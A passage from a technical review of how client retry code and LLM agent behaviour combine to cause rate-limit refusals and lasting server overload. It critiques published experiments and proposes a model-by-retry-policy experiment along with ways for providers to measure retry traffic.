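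Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents that retried independently would trigger the rate limit again, but they didn't test such agents. Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De tested them in *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, a Stanford course project. They ran 30 research sessions on a live OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, and changed only the code that decided when each request went out. The model would normally have chosen how many assistants to start and whether to do another round, so they fixed every session at eleven model calls to give each version of the code the same work.

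When the number of requests was the main limit, independent backoff led to 1,798 refused attempts, compared with about 300 for a shared queue. Yet across four combinations of limits and arrival patterns, the average session took from 7 percent less to 21 percent more time with independent backoff than with a first-come, first-served queue. Backoff was faster in only one combination, where sessions arrived in bursts and the number of requests was the main limit. Yalcinkaya and colleagues attribute this to the strict queue, in which requests at the front can hold up all those behind them. Backoff had its worst result when sessions arrived in bursts and the amount of text was the main limit. A queue that favoured sessions with few calls outstanding cut the average time by 18 to 35 percent compared with first-come, first-served.

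Refused requests and the time agents lose are different outcomes, and code can improve one while worsening the other. In emulations reported in *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2025), new retry rules that estimated congestion reduced errors by 70 to 97 percent for clients sharing an allowance, but the clients took 12 to 28 percent longer to finish.

### A hundred requests for fifteen places

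The most dramatic failure occurred in *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), which was designed to test whether a conversation survives when a proxy moves it from a failed provider to another one. Pandey and Singh both work at Metriqual, which makes such a proxy. In one trial, 100 conversations switched at once to Google's Gemini, on a free plan that allowed 15 requests a minute. Each refused request was retried exactly two seconds later.

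A hundred clients retrying every two seconds send 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. According to Pandey and Singh, the retries kept the allowance from recovering, which locked the clients out of the provider. The retry code's constant connection attempts also used up the network sockets on the client-side machine, and the proxy crashed.

They then changed to exponential backoff with jitter, and 750 switches went through without a dropped connection. They conclude that such backoff is "necessary and sufficient" to prevent the storm. But the successful runs also replaced Gemini with Anthropic as the second provider, so two things changed at once.

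Backoff alone could not have prevented most of the failures in the original test. The backoff settings allow five attempts, with waits of roughly 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds between them, so each request succeeds or finally fails within about 20 seconds. At 15 requests a minute, Gemini could accept at most 30 in that time, even if a new minute began partway through, so at least 70 of the 100 would fail. Adding jitter would not help, because it only spreads the requests across those 20 seconds, and Gemini would need about seven minutes to accept all 100.

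The original retries could have gone on forever only if the rate limiter counts refused requests against the allowance, since 3,000 attempts a minute can then keep it at zero. Otherwise, Gemini would accept 15 requests every minute, and all 100 would get through in about six minutes, however badly timed the retries were.

In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) reproduced the storm with 100 simulated agents and a mock provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. They tested fixed retries and backoff with jitter against the same provider, so differences between Gemini and Anthropic could not affect the comparison. The paper reports that backoff succeeded where fixed retries failed, but gives no failure rate for either. Its only failure rate is for the original storm, in which 25 percent of requests failed permanently. That is hard to reconcile with *ContinuityBench*, which reports that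 the storm disabled the whole system. One paper also gives the retry interval as two seconds, while the other gives one second as an example.

### Retries switched on and off

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, ran a much better controlled test on a real server. They served open models with vLLM, a program for running language models, and replayed the same traffic with different client code. The rate of incoming calls started at 60 percent of the server's capacity, rose to 270 percent for 107 seconds, then returned to 60 percent for twelve minutes. Clients gave up on an attempt after two minutes and, with retries on, tried up to three more times. In some runs the server also stopped working on a request as soon as its client gave up, which Zhang and Wang call cancellation.

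For the model Qwen2.5-7B, the calls that arrived after the surge fared as follows:

| Retries | Cancellation | Calls answered | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75% | 8 to 9 minutes |
| Off | On | 89–91% | 6 minutes |
| On | Off | none | not within 12 minutes |
| On | On | 13–15% | not within 12 minutes |

Two other models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also recovered in every run without retries and in no run with retries. Because the trigger was held constant, this is direct evidence that retry code can turn a passing surge into a lasting overload.

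After a smaller surge, to 150 percent of capacity, all three models recovered despite the retries. When the surge reached 200 percent, two recovered and Qwen2.5-7B didn't, though Zhang and Wang ran each combination only once. The two-minute timeout probably explains why the size of the surge mattered. From smallest to largest, the three surges left about 54, 107 and 182 seconds of work in the queue, and only the last clearly exceeded the timeout. An experimenter who tried just one size could have concluded that retries were harmless or that they were disastrous.

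Settings that help on their own can also fail when combined. Zhang and Wang tested coalescing, in which a proxy connects a retry to the work already under way for the same call instead of starting it again. With cancellation off, every call from the surge onward got an answer, though some were late. With immediate cancellation, no work was left for a retry to connect to, and the service didn't recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved the problem.

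The three models in this experiment only answered requests and did not decide whether to send them. New calls kept arriving on schedule however slow the server became, whereas many agents wait for each answer before sending the next request, which would have reduced the load. Li's experiments, described earlier, combined several models that did make such decisions, with and without automatic retries, but measured duplicate actions instead of congestion. No published experiment appears to have measured congestion in a comparison of this kind.

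### Crossing models with retry policies

An experiment that did both would give the same tasks to several models and run each model with each of several retry policies. The policies should include some in real use, such as the two retries in Anthropic's client library and the ten in Claude Code, as well as a policy of no retries and one with a shared queue like HiveMind's. Because settings can interfere with each other, as coalescing and cancellation did, comparing whole policies is safer than adjusting one setting at a time.

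All the agents would use one service of known capacity, such as a search tool, and the experimenter would slow it down for a short time. The models would run on separate servers that keep working normally, so the models could still react to the failures. A second version would overload the model's provider instead, so code would make nearly all the decisions until the provider responded again.

Two kinds of artificial agent would help to show which part of a model's behaviour matters:

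| Agent | What it does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Live model | Chooses each step and may repeat, change or drop a failed call | The model's full effect |
| Scripted agent | Repeats the requests that the model made when nothing failed | Comparison with the live model shows the effect of its reactions to failure |
| Random agent | Makes as many requests as the live model on average, but chooses independently | Comparison with the live model shows the effect of copies acting alike |

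The scripted agents also need to pause for as long as the live model does. A model takes several seconds to reply, so a script that answered instantly would send its requests much faster. Prompts have to stay fixed too, since Liu and colleagues found in *RetryBench* that reordering the options changed how often models retried.

Experimenters could borrow faults from *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026), which runs client programs through fifteen scenarios. The scenarios include a server that requests a three-second wait, one that never responds, and one that closes the connection after sending three of the eight pieces of a reply.

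The experiment should record at least the offered load, the useful work and the recovery time, because a failing server can look healthy if only its utilization is measured. In Zhang and Wang's runs with retries on and cancellation off, the server completed work at 95 to 98 percent of its capacity but answered none of the calls that arrived after the surge.

Each combination also needs several runs, especially near the point of collapse. When Zhang and Wang capped the server's queue at 338 requests, the service recovered in one of two runs with the same settings.

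### Dividing the result

Let *y*ₘ꜀ be the average logarithm of the offered load with model *m* and retry policy *c*. A standard way to divide the result is

$$y_{mc} = \mu + a_m + b_c + g_{mc}.$$

Here μ is the average over all combinations, *a*ₘ is how far a model typically departs from it, and *b*꜀ is how far a policy does. The remainder, *g*ₘ꜀, is the interaction, which neither the model nor the policy explains alone. The logarithm turns the earlier product of tasks, requests per task and attempts per request into a sum. So if one model makes 40 percent more requests than another under every policy, and one policy doubles the attempts for every model, the interaction is zero.

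Feedback changes that. Take the earlier 300-request server, whose clients time out after one second. Suppose one model's tasks produce 200 requests a second and another's produce 280, and a fault halves the server's speed for three seconds. The time to clear the queue after the fault is then:

| | No retries | One retry |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 200 requests a second | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
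| Model with 280 requests a second | about 20 seconds | never |

The retry makes no difference with the lighter model, because the queue never gets long enough for a request to time out. With the heavier model, the retry turns a 20-second delay into a permanent overload. Switching to the lighter model or removing the retry would prevent the overload, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it the code caused.

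Runs that never recover are also a problem for averages, because they have no recovery time. Zhang and Wang reported such runs as not recovered within the time they watched. An experimenter who does the same can compare the share of runs that recover under each combination.

Even when the effect can be divided into percentages for the code and the model, those percentages depend on what the experimenter chose to compare. An experiment that compares ten retries with none, using two similar models, will make the code look dominant. The model will look dominant if the experiment instead compares two retries with three and uses models as different as those in the finance test. It is more informative to report the effect of a realistic change, such as replacing last year's model with this year's or raising a limit from two retries to ten.

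Some interactions between code and model start in the provider's code. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) analyses a provider that sends queries to a weaker model when capacity is short. A user or agent who gets an unsatisfactory answer may ask again, so the earlier formula for models that repeat failed calls, 1/(1 − *pq*), gives the average number of attempts per task. In Sanabria's example, the weaker model needs 60 milliseconds per attempt instead of 100, but 60 percent of its answers fail, and 80 percent of those failures lead to another request. Each task then takes an average of 1.92 attempts and 115 milliseconds, which is 15 percent more capacity than the stronger model would use. This extra load results from both the routing code's switch to the weaker model and that model's mistakes.

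### What providers can already count

Experiments can separate the causes, but only records from real services can show how much of today's traffic consists of retries. Providers already receive much of the necessary information. Anthropic's Python library began sending a retry count with its requests in October 2024, according to the release notes in *pypi anthropic 0.35.0* (2024). OpenAI's library also sends one, and a later change to it, *feat(client): send X-Stainless-Read-Timeout header* (2025), added the client's read timeout. A provider can divide the number of requests with a count above zero by the total number of requests to get the share that were retries by its library. The timeout could help it estimate which clients have stopped waiting.

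This count would miss many retries. In the earlier example of a library call inside a loop of five tries, the provider can receive 15 requests. The library restarts its count on each pass through the loop, so five requests look like first attempts when only one is. Retries then appear to make up 67 percent of the requests, when the true share is 93 percent. A scaffold that turns off the library's retries and uses its own, as Claude Code reportedly does, could send a count of zero every time. OpenAI's code lets the caller replace or remove the count, so a scaffold can supply the right number or none at all.

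Requests that a model or user chooses to repeat also look new. In Sanabria's example, 48 percent of the requests in the provider's log would be repeats, and any of these might not carry a retry count. Sanabria points out that anyone who estimates demand from such a log has to subtract the repeats first.

Giving every attempt at the same call the same label would solve part of this problem. Zhang and Wang found that version 2.54.0 of OpenAI's Python library doesn't send such a label by default, but repeats any label the developer adds when it retries a call. Scaffolds could therefore start labelling calls now, with a second label to show whether the library, the scaffold or the model started the retry.

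Developers often can't see their own retries either. tianpan.co's *Hidden SDK Retries* (2026) explains that an application's logs and traces usually record a single call, which ends when the library's last attempt does. Gateways can show more. LiteLLM's *Response Headers* lists what this gateway, which connects applications to many providers, returns with an answer, including the number of retries, the number of switches to another deployment, and an identifier for tracing the call.

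No major model provider appears to have published what share of its traffic is retries. In Zhang and Wang's laboratory overload test, which was designed to fail, retries made up about 76 percent of traffic when retries were on and cancellation was off. That is close to the 75 percent expected when every call uses all four attempts.

A provider's daily average retry rate would not help much. Suppose retries make up 1 percent of requests for 23 hours, then traffic quadruples during a one-hour outage and 75 percent of it is retries. The daily average is 12 percent, which describes neither the normal hours nor the outage. Counts for each minute before, during and after an outage would show whether retries rose before the service failed or only afterwards, and how long they kept it overloaded.
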